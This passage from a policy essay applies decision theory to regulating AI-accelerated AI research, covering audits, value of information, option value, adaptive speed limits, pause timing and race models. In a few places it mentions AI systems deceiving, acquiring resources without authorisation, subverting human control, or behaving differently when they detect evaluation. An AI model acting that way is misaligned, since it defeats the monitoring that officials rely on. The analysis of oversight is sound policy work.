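The hybrid relies on estimates of the stakes only where mistakes in them would do little harm. Suppose preparing a cap costs 2, and a prepared cap would avert a further 10% of the loss compared with one that officials had to improvise. Suppose also that, if the danger is real, the evidence has a 50% chance of crossing the cap's threshold in time. With a loss of 1,000, preparation is worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 4%. With a loss of 100,000, it is worthwhile above 0.04%. If the larger figure is exaggerated, the government wastes 2 on preparation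 instead of 250 on a halt. Chan and colleagues' proposal is close to this design.

The best objection to the hybrid is that its evidence thresholds depend on a guess about the stakes. The 30% threshold for a cap assumes a loss of 1,000, and if the loss is ten times as large, a government that waits for 30% will wait far too long. A legislature can't avoid this guess, but it can make it in public, before anyone knows which company will reach a threshold first, and review it on a fixed schedule. It could also set lower thresholds for a few dangers that would be both sudden and irreversible, just as the Supreme Court left room for a lower threshold for bombs. Having a halt ready still makes it easier for a later government to order one for bad reasons, so the law that authorises the preparation should also require officials to publish the evidence they act on, or show it to a court if it is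 secret.

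## What cheap early measures are worth for the information they bring

Reporting duties and outside evaluators are useful mainly because they give officials information before they decide whether to impose a waiting period, a cap or a halt. Decision theorists have a standard way to estimate the value of such information.

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. To calculate it, officials work out the expected result of the best decision they could make now. They then list the possible findings, work out the expected result of the best decision after each one, and average those results, weighted by how likely each finding is. The value is this average minus the first figure. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, a paper about the Great Barrier Reef, traces the method to Howard Raiffa and Robert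 Schlaifer's work at Harvard in 1961. Ronald Howard developed it further in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

A finding that wouldn't change the decision is worth nothing. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a policy that halves air pollution from transport. The policy is worth adopting if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year, but the best estimate is 375, with a plausible range of about 120 to 800, so on that evidence a government should not adopt it. Research showing that the true number was 200 would gain nothing, because the government still wouldn't adopt the policy. If the research instead showed that the number was 620, the government would adopt it, and the research would have been worth the 120 strokes a year above the break-even point.

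### The value of an audit

On the illustrative ladder, with a loss of 1,000 and a prior of 10%, the best immediate decision is to require reporting, with or without evaluators, at an expected total cost of 99. Now suppose the government can order an audit first. The audit raises an alarm in 80% of cases where dangerous acceleration is under way and in 20% of cases where it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the results would be:

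| Audit result | Situations | Danger is real in | Posterior | Best decision | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 260 | 80 | 31% | Cap on computing power | 280 |
| No alarm | 740 | 20 | 2.7% | No measures | 27 |

The average is:

0.26 × 280 + 0.74 × 27 = 92.8

The audit therefore lowers the expected cost by 6.2, from 99 to 92.8. For a government that would otherwise only require reporting, 5.9 of this reduction comes from imposing a cap after an alarm and 0.3 from dropping the reporting rule after a clean result.

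Reporting and evaluators together cost 4. If they could produce an audit this good, they would be worth that cost even if they averted no harm while gathering the information, because 92.8 plus 4 is 96.8, which is less than 99.

A less accurate audit might not be worth the money. If it raises an alarm in 60% of real cases and 40% of the others, an alarm raises the probability only to 14%, and a clean result lowers it only to 7%. The government would do best to choose evaluators after an alarm and reporting after a clean result, which is roughly what it would have done anyway. The expected cost is 0.42 × 139.7 + 0.58 × 68.6, or 98.5, so the gain is only about 0.5.

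Perfect knowledge, like that from the conclusive inquiry described earlier, would lower the expected cost by 34, to 65. No investigation could be worth more than 34, so that figure is a useful first check on any expensive proposal to study the problem.

### How the value depends on the prior

The same audit can be worth a lot to one official and nothing to another.

| Prior | Best decision now | Gain from the 60%/40% audit | Gain from the 80%/20% audit | Gain from perfect knowledge |
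|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No measures | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 10% | Reporting, perhaps evaluators | 0.5 | 6.2 | 34 |
| 25% | Waiting period | 3.0 | 24.9 | 70 |
| 50% | Cap | 0 | 25.0 | 80 |
| 90% | Halt | 0 | 0 | 25 |

If an official starts at 1%, an alarm from the better audit raises the probability only to 3.9%, which is too low to justify even a reporting rule. If an official starts at 90%, a clean result lowers it to 69%, which is still just enough for a halt. Neither official should pay for the audit, because its result wouldn't change their decision. The audit is worth most to people who are considering serious restrictions but are unsure about them.

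The method can also help officials decide what to study. Suppose the loss is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000, and the probability of dangerous acceleration is 10%. Learning the true size of the loss would be worth about 78, and learning whether the danger is real would be worth about 181. Once officials knew whether it was real, learning the size of the loss would add only about 10. Evidence about acceleration is also much easier to collect than evidence about the loss.

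### Which reports could change a decision

An official who starts at a 10% probability needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 1.7 to support a waiting period and at least 3.9 to support a cap. Much of what AI companies now report probably falls short of that.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on staff productivity and their use of AI agents in research. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has proposed a level at which these figures would trigger limits, and none of the figures measures how well staff understand the work. Productivity figures would probably rise whether or not the acceleration was dangerous. Staff surveys can be even less useful. METR concluded that Anthropic's survey gave little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of how the company worded and framed the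 questions, and partly because people answer such questions unreliably.

IFP lists many other things that companies could disclose, and a few of them look more likely to change a decision:

- **Sources of progress:** how much of the improvement comes from better algorithms, and how much from computing power or data.
- **Who designs the experiments:** how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed.
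- **The hidden gap:** how far a company's internal models are ahead of the ones it has released.

These figures would show more directly whether AI is driving the progress. Officials also need to know whether safeguards are keeping up. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert human control. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the question of what minimal set of indicators companies should report. It would be sensible to start with the indicators that could lead officials to decide a threshold has been crossed.

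American law requires almost none of this. IFP notes that California and New York make companies publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but don't require disclosures specific to automated research. IFP would keep reporting of most metrics voluntary and require companies to disclose only information about risk management. But companies have the least reason to volunteer the figures that would lead to a cap.

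Embedded evaluators could avoid this problem because they can ask for evidence that a company would not publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Anthropic also showed METR some results of its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to place staff inside companies, and recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the centre.

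### Indicators and warnings

Intelligence agencies have long had to decide which facts are worth collecting. In *A Value for Information*, a declassified CIA article, Oldham asks whether it was more useful to know the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles or of Soviet interceptors. In value-of-information terms, the answer depends on which number would have changed American plans.

One method agencies use is *indications and warning*. Analysts first list the signs they would expect if a threat were developing, called indicators. They then look for documented evidence of each sign, called an indication. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the method to AI systems that escape human control. It proposes seven indicators, such as deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5.

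The scale would need changes before a government could use it to track dangerous acceleration. Level 4 includes measurable harm, and by then it is very late to decide on a waiting period. All seven indicators have already appeared in experiments or real use, so seeing one again should barely change anyone's estimate. Analysts would need to track how often the indicators appear and how serious they are.

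To detect acceleration, analysts might watch for a company that moves chips from serving customers to research, gets more research done with fewer new hires, or holds back its best model for longer. Each sign could have another explanation. Suppose each has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. One sign would then raise the probability of acceleration from 10% to 15%, just short of the threshold for a waiting period. All three, if they don't all reflect the same business decision, would have a combined ratio of about 4.1 and raise the probability from 10% to 31%, which is enough for a cap.

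Outsiders can collect some of this evidence without a company's help. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts and rated 12 traces that an out-of-control AI system might leave. They rated five highly valuable for detection, but only two of those five highly feasible to collect: transcripts that users share, and output that is suspiciously thorough or sophisticated for the task. Many of the most revealing traces, such as internal records of what a model did, are available only to companies. Bollinger and colleagues therefore see public sources as a supplement to inside access. For Chinese companies, which American evaluators can't inspect directly, IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies do indications-and-warning analysis.

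### Pilot early, commit late

Businesses face a similar choice when they adopt new technology. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system across the whole business now, run a small pilot, or wait. Installing the system earns money immediately, but the firm can't recover the installation cost, and the system may benefit only partly from later improvements in AI. A pilot costs less and builds skills the firm can use if it installs a system later. A pilot is better than waiting when the expected value of those skills exceeds the pilot's cost.

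In one of Tewari's examples, a full system would capture only 20% of later improvements. The pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014, and installing the full system immediately loses 0.098. If the system would capture 80% of improvements, installing it immediately is the best option, worth 0.358. Faster expected progress can therefore make a pilot more attractive and a full commitment less attractive.

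Reporting and evaluators are like the pilot, and a long halt is like the full commitment. Evaluators who had spent a year inside a company would know how it uses its chips, so they could help enforce a cap. The audit calculation leaves out this benefit, so it somewhat underestimates the value of evaluators.

The comparison has limits. Tewari works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI and chose the numbers for illustration. A government that waits may face harm it can't undo, rather than the financial loss a firm may face. Work on quasi-option value covers how much an irreversible choice should change the calculation.

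### Findings that arrive too late

The figure of 6.2 is based on an audit that takes no time. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) account for delay in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*. They compare two hypothetical safety tests for a chemical that reaches 350 million people. One takes a year and costs $5,000. The other takes five years, costs $5 million and gives a much more precise result.

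In the scenario where the chemical's toxicity was most uncertain at the start, a regulator who weighed costs against health benefits would gain about $7 billion from the quick test. The slow test would leave society about $2.3 billion worse off than deciding immediately, because people would remain exposed for years while the regulator waited. If the regulator knew more about the chemical at the start, the slow test would be worth doing, but the quick one would still give a far better return.

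Hagiwara and colleagues also consider a regulator who is not allowed to act until the evidence is strong. For that regulator, running a test is never worse than having no test, because without one the regulator would do nothing. Requiring strong evidence can therefore hide the harm of waiting for a slow study.

The same thing can happen on the response ladder. Suppose the government takes no measures until the 80%/20% audit is finished, and by then each measure averts only 80% as much harm as it would have at the start. The audit's advantage over acting immediately falls from 6.2 to 3.4. If the measures avert only half as much harm as at the start, the advantage disappears. So if research is speeding up, getting a rough answer within a month may be worth more than waiting a year for a precise one.

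### Companies that game or withhold evidence

Companies may try to game an audit because a bad result could trigger a cap. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on documents and answers that Anthropic supplied, and METR cautioned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that some AI systems behave differently when they detect that someone is evaluating them, which may also distort a test.

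If companies can hide half of the real cases that the 80%/20% audit would otherwise catch, the audit raises an alarm in only 40% of real cases. Its value then falls from 6.2 to about 1.0, which is less than the evaluators cost. This assumes that officials know about the gaming and allow for it. If they trust the audit as before, they will drop all measures after clean results, which are much weaker evidence than they think. The expected cost is then 103.6, which is worse than having no audit.

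*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats AI regulation as a problem of designing rules for companies that respond strategically to them. Evaluators with direct access to computer logs would be harder to fool than those who rely on prepared summaries, though outsiders might still see only a redacted version of the evaluators' findings.

Companies can also disclose too much. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes "information capture", in which companies use the volume and technical complexity of information to gain control over a regulator's decisions. A reporting rule that produces thousands of pages a month may help companies with large policy teams more than it helps a small government office. A short list of required figures would reduce this risk.

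### Questions that more data can't answer

Some uncertainty remains however much data officials collect. Economists call this an *identification problem*. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the example of survey nonresponse. A larger survey with the same response rate does not reveal what the people who didn't answer would have said.

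Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether AI has doubled their output. Three say yes, 12 say no and five don't answer. The share who would say yes could be anywhere from 15% to 40%. Asking 2,000 researchers wouldn't narrow that range if the answers came back in the same proportions. Anthropic removed this uncertainty in its own survey by assuming that everyone who didn't answer would have said no.

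The most important missing data is how fast Anthropic would have improved its models since October 2025 without AI's help. Nobody can observe this, so METR had to guess how much of the speed-up AI had caused. More test scores won't fill this gap. Dominitz and Manski explain that only a different kind of data or an added assumption can, and that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

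A company could get different data by randomly assigning some research teams to work without its newest model for a few months. The results might still be unclear, because some researchers might break the rules or borrow ideas from teams that have the model. A waiting period would allow a cruder comparison, because officials could see how much research slowed while everyone used the older model. Anthropic's 14-day wait is probably too short for them to measure the slowdown well.

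Officials can sometimes act without knowing whether AI research is still accelerating. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests that when the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, an assessor should ask whether the same action is justified under each. Reporting could be worthwhile whether research is still accelerating or has settled at a faster pace. A halt is much harder to justify if the pace has settled, so officials considering one need to tell which is happening.

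### Information that helps competitors

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because the details could help rivals speed up, and that risk can outweigh the value of an audit. Suppose publishing the results of the 80%/20% audit raised the probability of dangerous acceleration from 10% to 11%. The expected loss would then be 100.5, so even a free audit would do more harm than good.

IFP considers this risk manageable for most information, except some new breakthroughs, because leading companies probably already know the general technical trends. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could give sensitive figures only to auditors or key officials. This would preserve most of the information's value, as long as the people who see it can advise on the decision.

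### Studying the problem instead of acting

Governments can also use cheap early measures as an excuse to put off expensive ones. *The Value of Information*, a blog post from the Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, objects that regulators depend on scientific evidence that is slow and costly to produce and that opponents can dispute endlessly. It argues that officials should weigh the benefit of new information against the benefit of deciding now.

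Governments often don't have to choose between acting and learning more. At a probability of 25%, the illustrative ladder already justifies a waiting period, which a government would give up if it stopped at evaluators "until we know more." It could instead impose the waiting period now, run the audit at the same time, and then tighten or relax the rules.

Tewari warns that a pilot without a rule for when to expand or abandon it can become a permanent expense, and this danger is greatest when nobody has said what the evidence is for. A reporting law could avoid this by stating in advance which findings would lead to a waiting period or a cap, and which would end the measures. It could also start a waiting period on a fixed date unless evaluators had shown by then that it was unnecessary. A company that delayed the audit would then make the restriction more likely.

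## When keeping options open favours restriction and when it favours waiting

Imposing a waiting period while an audit runs makes most sense if the government can lift it after a clean result. Henry (1974), *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, explains why the ability to change course is valuable, using the example of a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who spare the forests can still build the road later, but they can't restore the forests if they cut them down and then learn that people value them highly. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

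Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion about developing wild land. They used the term *quasi-option value* for the extra value of keeping a choice open while people learn more.

### A choice over two periods

In an invented example, restricting AI research causes a loss of 12 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that dangerous acceleration is under way, and if it is, allowing the research causes a permanent loss of 200. A government that must commit to one policy for both periods should allow the research, because the expected loss is 20 if it allows the research and 24 if it restricts it.

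Now suppose officials will find out before the second period whether the danger is real. If they restrict research now, they pay 12 for the first period and another 12 only in the one case in ten where the danger turns out to be real:

12 + 0.1 × 12 = 13.2

This is less than 20, so the government should restrict research now, even though the danger is no more likely than before and restriction costs no less. The quasi-option value is 24 − 13.2, or 10.8. The prospect of learning also lowers the probability of danger above which restriction is worthwhile, from 12% to about 6.4%.

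The result depends on how much officials learn and whether they can act on it. The table includes the stronger (80%/20%) and weaker (60%/40%) audits from the previous section.

| Before the second period | Expected cost of restricting now | Expected cost of allowing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials learn nothing | 24 | 20 | Allow |
| Officials learn the truth and can lift the restriction | 13.2 | 20 | Restrict |
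| Officials see the 80%/20% audit and can lift the restriction | 19.1 | 20 | Restrict |
| Officials see the 60%/40% audit and can lift the restriction | 24 | 20 | Allow |
| Officials learn the truth but can't lift the restriction | 24 | 20 | Allow |

The weaker audit adds nothing because even a clean result would leave enough doubt to justify keeping the restriction. The last row is the most difficult for supporters of early action because a government that can never lift a restriction gains nothing from learning that it was unnecessary.

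Most real cases lie between the second and last rows. If officials find no danger, industry will press them to lift the restriction, but the agency that runs it may resist. In this example, restricting now is better if the chance that the government would lift an unnecessary restriction is above 37%.

### The same idea in business investment

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised a similar idea among economists who study investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) points out that firms usually can't recover the money they invest but can often delay investing. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives a simple example. A firm can pay 1 for a project that will return either 2 or nothing, with equal probability. Investing today breaks even on average. If the firm waits until it knows the return, it will invest only if the return is 2, so half the time it gains 1.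 Waiting is therefore worth 0.5, or slightly less because the gain comes later.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was formally equivalent to quasi-option value, but Traeger explains that later work found a difference. Quasi-option value is the benefit of learning for someone who has already decided to hold back. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the net benefit of holding back and learning, compared with the best choice someone could make now without expecting to learn.

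In the two-period example, the quasi-option value is 10.8. The best choice without learning is to allow research, with a loss of 20, so Dixit and Pindyck's value is 20 − 13.2, or 6.8. The two values differ by 4, which is the advantage that allowing research had before officials took learning into account. Both measures lead to the same decision, but adding them together would count the benefit of learning twice.

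A temporary restriction is worthwhile only if the lasting damage it does is no more than 6.8. If one period of restriction would permanently set back the country's AI industry by 10, the government should allow the research instead.

### Why irreversibility cuts both ways

A government can regret a restriction as well as a failure to restrict. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes this problem in climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to emit less until scientists know how harmful they are. But a country that builds expensive pollution controls can't get its money back if the gases turn out to be fairly harmless, which is a reason to build fewer controls for now. Simulations have produced conflicting results about which effect is stronger.

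An irreversible step also matters only if people might later want to reverse it. Ulph and Ulph argued in 1994 that irreversibility may not require lower greenhouse gas emissions today. If a country might later want to emit less, but would never want to remove gases from the atmosphere, being unable to remove them does not restrict its choices.

The two-period example assumed that allowing research for one period would cause the whole loss. Dangerous acceleration might instead do its damage gradually, so that a government could allow research at first and still prevent much of the harm later. If a quarter of the loss became irreversible in the first period, allowing research and then restricting it if necessary would have an expected cost of:

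0.1 × (50 + 12) = 6.2

Restricting research from the start would still result in a loss of 13.2, so the government should allow research and watch for evidence. It should restrict from the start only if more than 60% of the loss would become irreversible before the evidence arrived. Two officials who agree on the probability and size of the danger may therefore disagree about restricting research now because one expects a sudden disaster and the other a gradual one.

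### When better evidence later means more caution now

Larry Epstein worked out in 1980 when the prospect of better evidence should make people more cautious today. De Lara (2009), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect*, restates and extends the result. The comparison uses a function, J(*a*, *p*), which is the best result officials can expect if their first decision was *a* and the evidence has since moved their probability of danger to *p*. To compare allowing with restricting, take the difference:

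J(allow, *p*) − J(restrict, *p*)

Better evidence favours restriction if a graph of this difference against *p* curves downwards, and allowing if it curves upwards. If the graph is a straight line, better evidence does not affect the first decision.

In the original two-period example, a government that allows research has no decision left to make, so its expected loss is a straight line, 200*p*. A government that restricts research can choose the smaller of 12 and 200*p* in the second period, so its expected loss bends at a probability of 6%, above which it would keep restricting. The bend makes the expected loss from restricting, minus that from allowing, curve downwards, so the prospect of better evidence favours restriction. If the restriction were permanent, the bend would disappear. If allowing were reversible and restricting were not, the bend would be in the expected loss from allowing,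 and better evidence would favour allowing.

The prospect of better evidence is a reason for caution when caution leaves people more able to use that evidence. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* similarly finds that irreversibility justifies holding back if information is more valuable when people have more flexibility.

This rule can fail depending on people's attitude to risk. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) consider a product whose consumption may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how much. They find that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence here means how strongly people save when the future becomes more uncertain.

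The condition is demanding because people who expect better information can accept more risk now, knowing they will be able to avoid the worst outcomes later. Under the logarithmic utility that Jones used to value economic growth, prudence is exactly twice risk aversion, so prudence exactly offsets this effect. If people are more averse to risk than logarithmic utility implies, as economists often assume, the prospect of better science is a reason for less prevention now, unless irreversibility outweighs it. Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has a weak economic basis once such effects are taken into account.

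Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) found that some conclusions about option value need changing when people can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing. The simple argument about option value therefore fits a halt better than it fits a cap on computing power, which a government can set at any level.

### What each measure leaves behind

The next table grades each measure on the illustrative ladder by how much of it officials could undo. The grades are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these measures on AI research.

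| Measure | How fast officials could end it | What might remain afterwards | What the country might lose for good without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Immediately | Details that rivals have already read, and an office with a reason to preserve itself | A record of how research changed as AI took over more of it |
| Outside evaluators | Within weeks | Company secrets in the heads of former evaluators, and a larger agency | An early view of problems inside a company |
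| Waiting period | Immediately | A slightly smaller lead over rivals, and deaths that earlier medicines would have prevented | The chance to examine a model before it helps build its successor |
| Cap on computing power | Within weeks | A much smaller lead, abandoned projects and researchers who have changed jobs | Control over discoveries that spread once someone has made them |
| Halt | Immediately in law, but perhaps years in practice | Dispersed teams, wary investors and a rival in front | Control over a dangerous AI system |

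A leak of a model's weights is the clearest example of an event that nobody can undo. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. If a company builds a dangerous model and someone steals the weights, halting research later will not get them back. Restricting research reduces this risk only by delaying the models that thieves would most want, so companies would still have to protect the models they already have.

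A country that loses its lead can sometimes regain it, but might never do so if the new leader was by then using AI to speed up its research. Whether dispersed teams can be reassembled depends mostly on how long the delay lasts. Researchers can return after two months, but after two years many will have new employers, possibly abroad.

Even the mildest measures can be hard to undo, because an agency that monitors AI companies will have staff, a budget and political allies that make it harder to close. Expiry dates help only if officials let measures expire. A legislature that renews a restriction every year without looking at the evidence has in effect made it permanent, so the restriction belongs in the last row of the two-period table.

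The 2026 interruptions at Anthropic and OpenAI are mildly reassuring on this point, because both ended within weeks. But neither involved a new agency or law, and the government could use export controls the same way again.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Arrow and Fisher assumed that evidence arrives with time, whatever people do. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable for the value of a forest but doubtful for AI research, where much of the evidence comes from the research itself.

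If officials in the two-period example could learn only by letting the research go ahead, restricting it would produce no evidence. The loss from restriction would go back to 24, and the government should allow the research. A small trial might be a good compromise. Suppose the government lets a tenth of the research continue, which is enough to show whether the danger is real but causes only a tenth of the loss if it is. Restricting the other nine tenths causes a loss of 10.8, the trial adds an expected loss of 2, and the second period adds an average of 1.2. The total is 14, only slightly more than the 13.2 expected if evidence arrived by itself.

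This is a reason to prefer a cap to a halt, provided that a small amount of research is both informative and safe. It might not be safe, because a single dangerous system might do as much harm as ten.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) sorts earlier economic models of technology regulation in the same way. It lists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) as a model of learning by waiting, and Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) and Gans (2025) as models of learning by doing. Learning by waiting delays the benefits of a technology, while learning by doing risks expanding a dangerous one until the expansion can't be reversed. The paper's own model includes both.

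### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In their model, a company decides in each period how far to develop or deploy a technology, and it can never go back to a lower level. The company may know more than the government about the dangers. It may also care less than the government about harm to society, or gain more than its share if things go well. The government can use taxes, subsidies, fixed limits or any combination of them.

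Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an *adaptive speed limit* gives the best worst-case guarantee. The government sets a maximum level for each period and revises later maximums as it learns. The company can choose any level up to the maximum and pays no tax. "Worst case" here covers anything the company might privately know and any preferences it could have in the model.

The proof has two parts:

1. **What any policy can guarantee.** If the company happens to know nothing that the government doesn't, no policy can do better than the government choosing the company's pace directly. No policy can therefore guarantee more than that.
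2. **Why the speed limit achieves it.** A better-informed company can't exceed the limit. It may choose to go more slowly, either because it has seen bad news or because it wants to be able to stop at a low level if bad news comes. The company takes harm less seriously than society does, so if even the company prefers to slow down, society benefits too.

A second theorem shows that if the technology can have only a limited number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the government never has reason to replace. This matters for credibility, because companies would ignore a strict policy if they expected the government to prefer a different one a year later.

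The guarantee holds whatever the company knows or wants, but it doesn't protect against the government's own mistakes. To set the limit, officials must estimate how likely the technology is to be dangerous and how large the harms and benefits could be. If those estimates are wrong, the limit will be wrong too. The model also includes only one company and no foreign rival, and it assumes that the government can measure the technology's level and enforce the limit.

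Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is only partly a speed limit in this sense. It would slow companies down, but to be adaptive it would also need regular revision as new evidence came in. A cap on computing power that officials reviewed every few months would be closer to what Koh and Sanguanmoo describe.

### When a pause is worth the time

Time can make a technology safer as well as better understood. Gan, whose estimates for safety research appeared earlier, distinguishes between the risk of running the current model, which recurs every month, and the risk of each step up to a more capable model. While a pause lasts, it removes the second risk but not the first.

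A short pause therefore reduces the total risk if:

*mA* > *w*

Here *m* is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the total danger still ahead, and *w* is the monthly danger of continuing to run the current model. Gan measures danger as a hazard, which adds up over time. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the full-speed transition from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 (equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe) and *w* is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the hazard by about 0.117. By month 16 a pause increases the hazard, because running the current model is already dangerous and little later danger remains for safety research to prevent.

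A later pause can be better than an early one, because better models may make safety research more productive and what researchers learn from early models may not apply to later ones. If productivity triples over the transition and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time for a year-long pause moves from the start to about month 9. But the benefit of waiting is small. The later pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate one.

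If safety research achieves nothing, the effect of a pause depends on how computing power changes during it. A company whose supply of chips keeps growing can move through the later stages faster once it restarts, so it spends less time running its most dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, a year-long pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points for this reason alone, while a pause after month 13 raises it. This result assumes that each step is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes a step more dangerous, the unused computing power that builds up during a pause (a compute overhang) could make the pause harmful overall.

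Gan also compares rules that limit risk with rules that set a fixed delay. A limit on monthly risk that delays AI by 12 months under the AI Futures Project's assumptions would delay it by 25 months if safety research were half as productive, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A fixed pause has the opposite problem, because its length is known but the amount of risk it will remove is not.

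### How a race erodes the value of waiting

A government gains less by keeping its options open if someone else can close them. The two-period example can be extended to include a foreign rival that might cause the same catastrophe while the government waits. If the danger is real and the rival goes ahead, the restriction achieves nothing. In this version, restricting is better than allowing only if the chance that the rival goes ahead is below about 36%.

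Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a more pessimistic argument. Two players are racing to launch advanced AI. The winner takes a prize worth *V* and pays a development cost *I*. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, their expected results are:

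leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better than following whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however bad the catastrophe would be. But launching has a positive expected value for the leader only if *V* is above [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it will launch even though they expect to lose.

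For example, suppose development costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 400. A player would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but launching is worthwhile in itself only if it exceeds 112.5. Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises the second figure to 212.5 and leaves the first unchanged, so a greater danger widens the suicide region between them.

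Wanting to prevent a catastrophe can make a race worse. If one player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, launching first seems to reduce the expected loss from a catastrophe by 20 units, twice the cost of development. That player would launch even if there were no prize. If each side believes it is the more careful one, both will hurry.

Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will launch if the player doesn't. The player can therefore only lead or follow, because the two can't both wait. If one side's restraint makes the other less likely to launch, the catastrophe no longer cancels out. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of moving first. Together, the two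 models suggest that countries should negotiate before either side thinks the other is about to launch.

Waiting could also be safer than Tan's equations imply, because a follower who doesn't launch may gain time to prepare defences, and a catastrophe may not hurt both sides equally. Still, Gollier and Treich (2003) reached a similar conclusion about ordinary pollution, finding that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when the problem is global.

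A government can change the incentives of the companies under its control. Tan shows that the suicide region disappears if the leader alone faces an extra penalty of 2*D* when its AI causes a catastrophe. No company could pay that after a global disaster, and there might be no court left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that companies deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate. A smaller deposit would still reduce the danger, but a company might forfeit it if the prize were large enough.

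The other approach is to leave the loser better off. In the example where a catastrophe does damage of 400, guaranteeing the loser about 47% of the prize would remove the incentive to launch sooner than is best for the two players jointly. Between countries, this would require a treaty that the winner would honour.

Inspections would help at first, because a player who knows that its rival is years from launching can wait. Towards the end they could do harm, because a player who sees that its rival is about to win may launch an unsafe system to try to beat it. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the prize.

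## How long to watch the data before escalating

An adaptive speed limit needs a rule for when new data justify changing it. AI progress is uneven even when its underlying pace is steady, so one month of rapid progress may not mean that the pace has increased. If officials react to every such month, they will raise many false alarms, but waiting until they are certain may mean acting a year too late.

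Statisticians call this the *change-point problem*. Readings arrive one after another, and at some unknown moment the process that generates them changes. The watcher wants to raise an alarm soon after that moment but rarely before it. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) lists applications from factory quality control to noticing the start of an epidemic. In one example, the average reading rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. The change is too small to see on a graph, but a statistical rule detects it after about 500 more readings.

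### Adding up small pieces of evidence

Walter Shewhart's control chart, an early tool for factories, raises an alarm when a single reading falls outside set limits. It ignores all previous readings, so it is slow to detect small changes. In the 1950s the statistician E. S. Page (not the legal scholar cited earlier) proposed adding up the evidence instead. Page's method is called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum":

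W<sub>t</sub> = max(0, W<sub>t−1</sub> + log[f₁(x<sub>t</sub>) / f₀(x<sub>t</sub>)])

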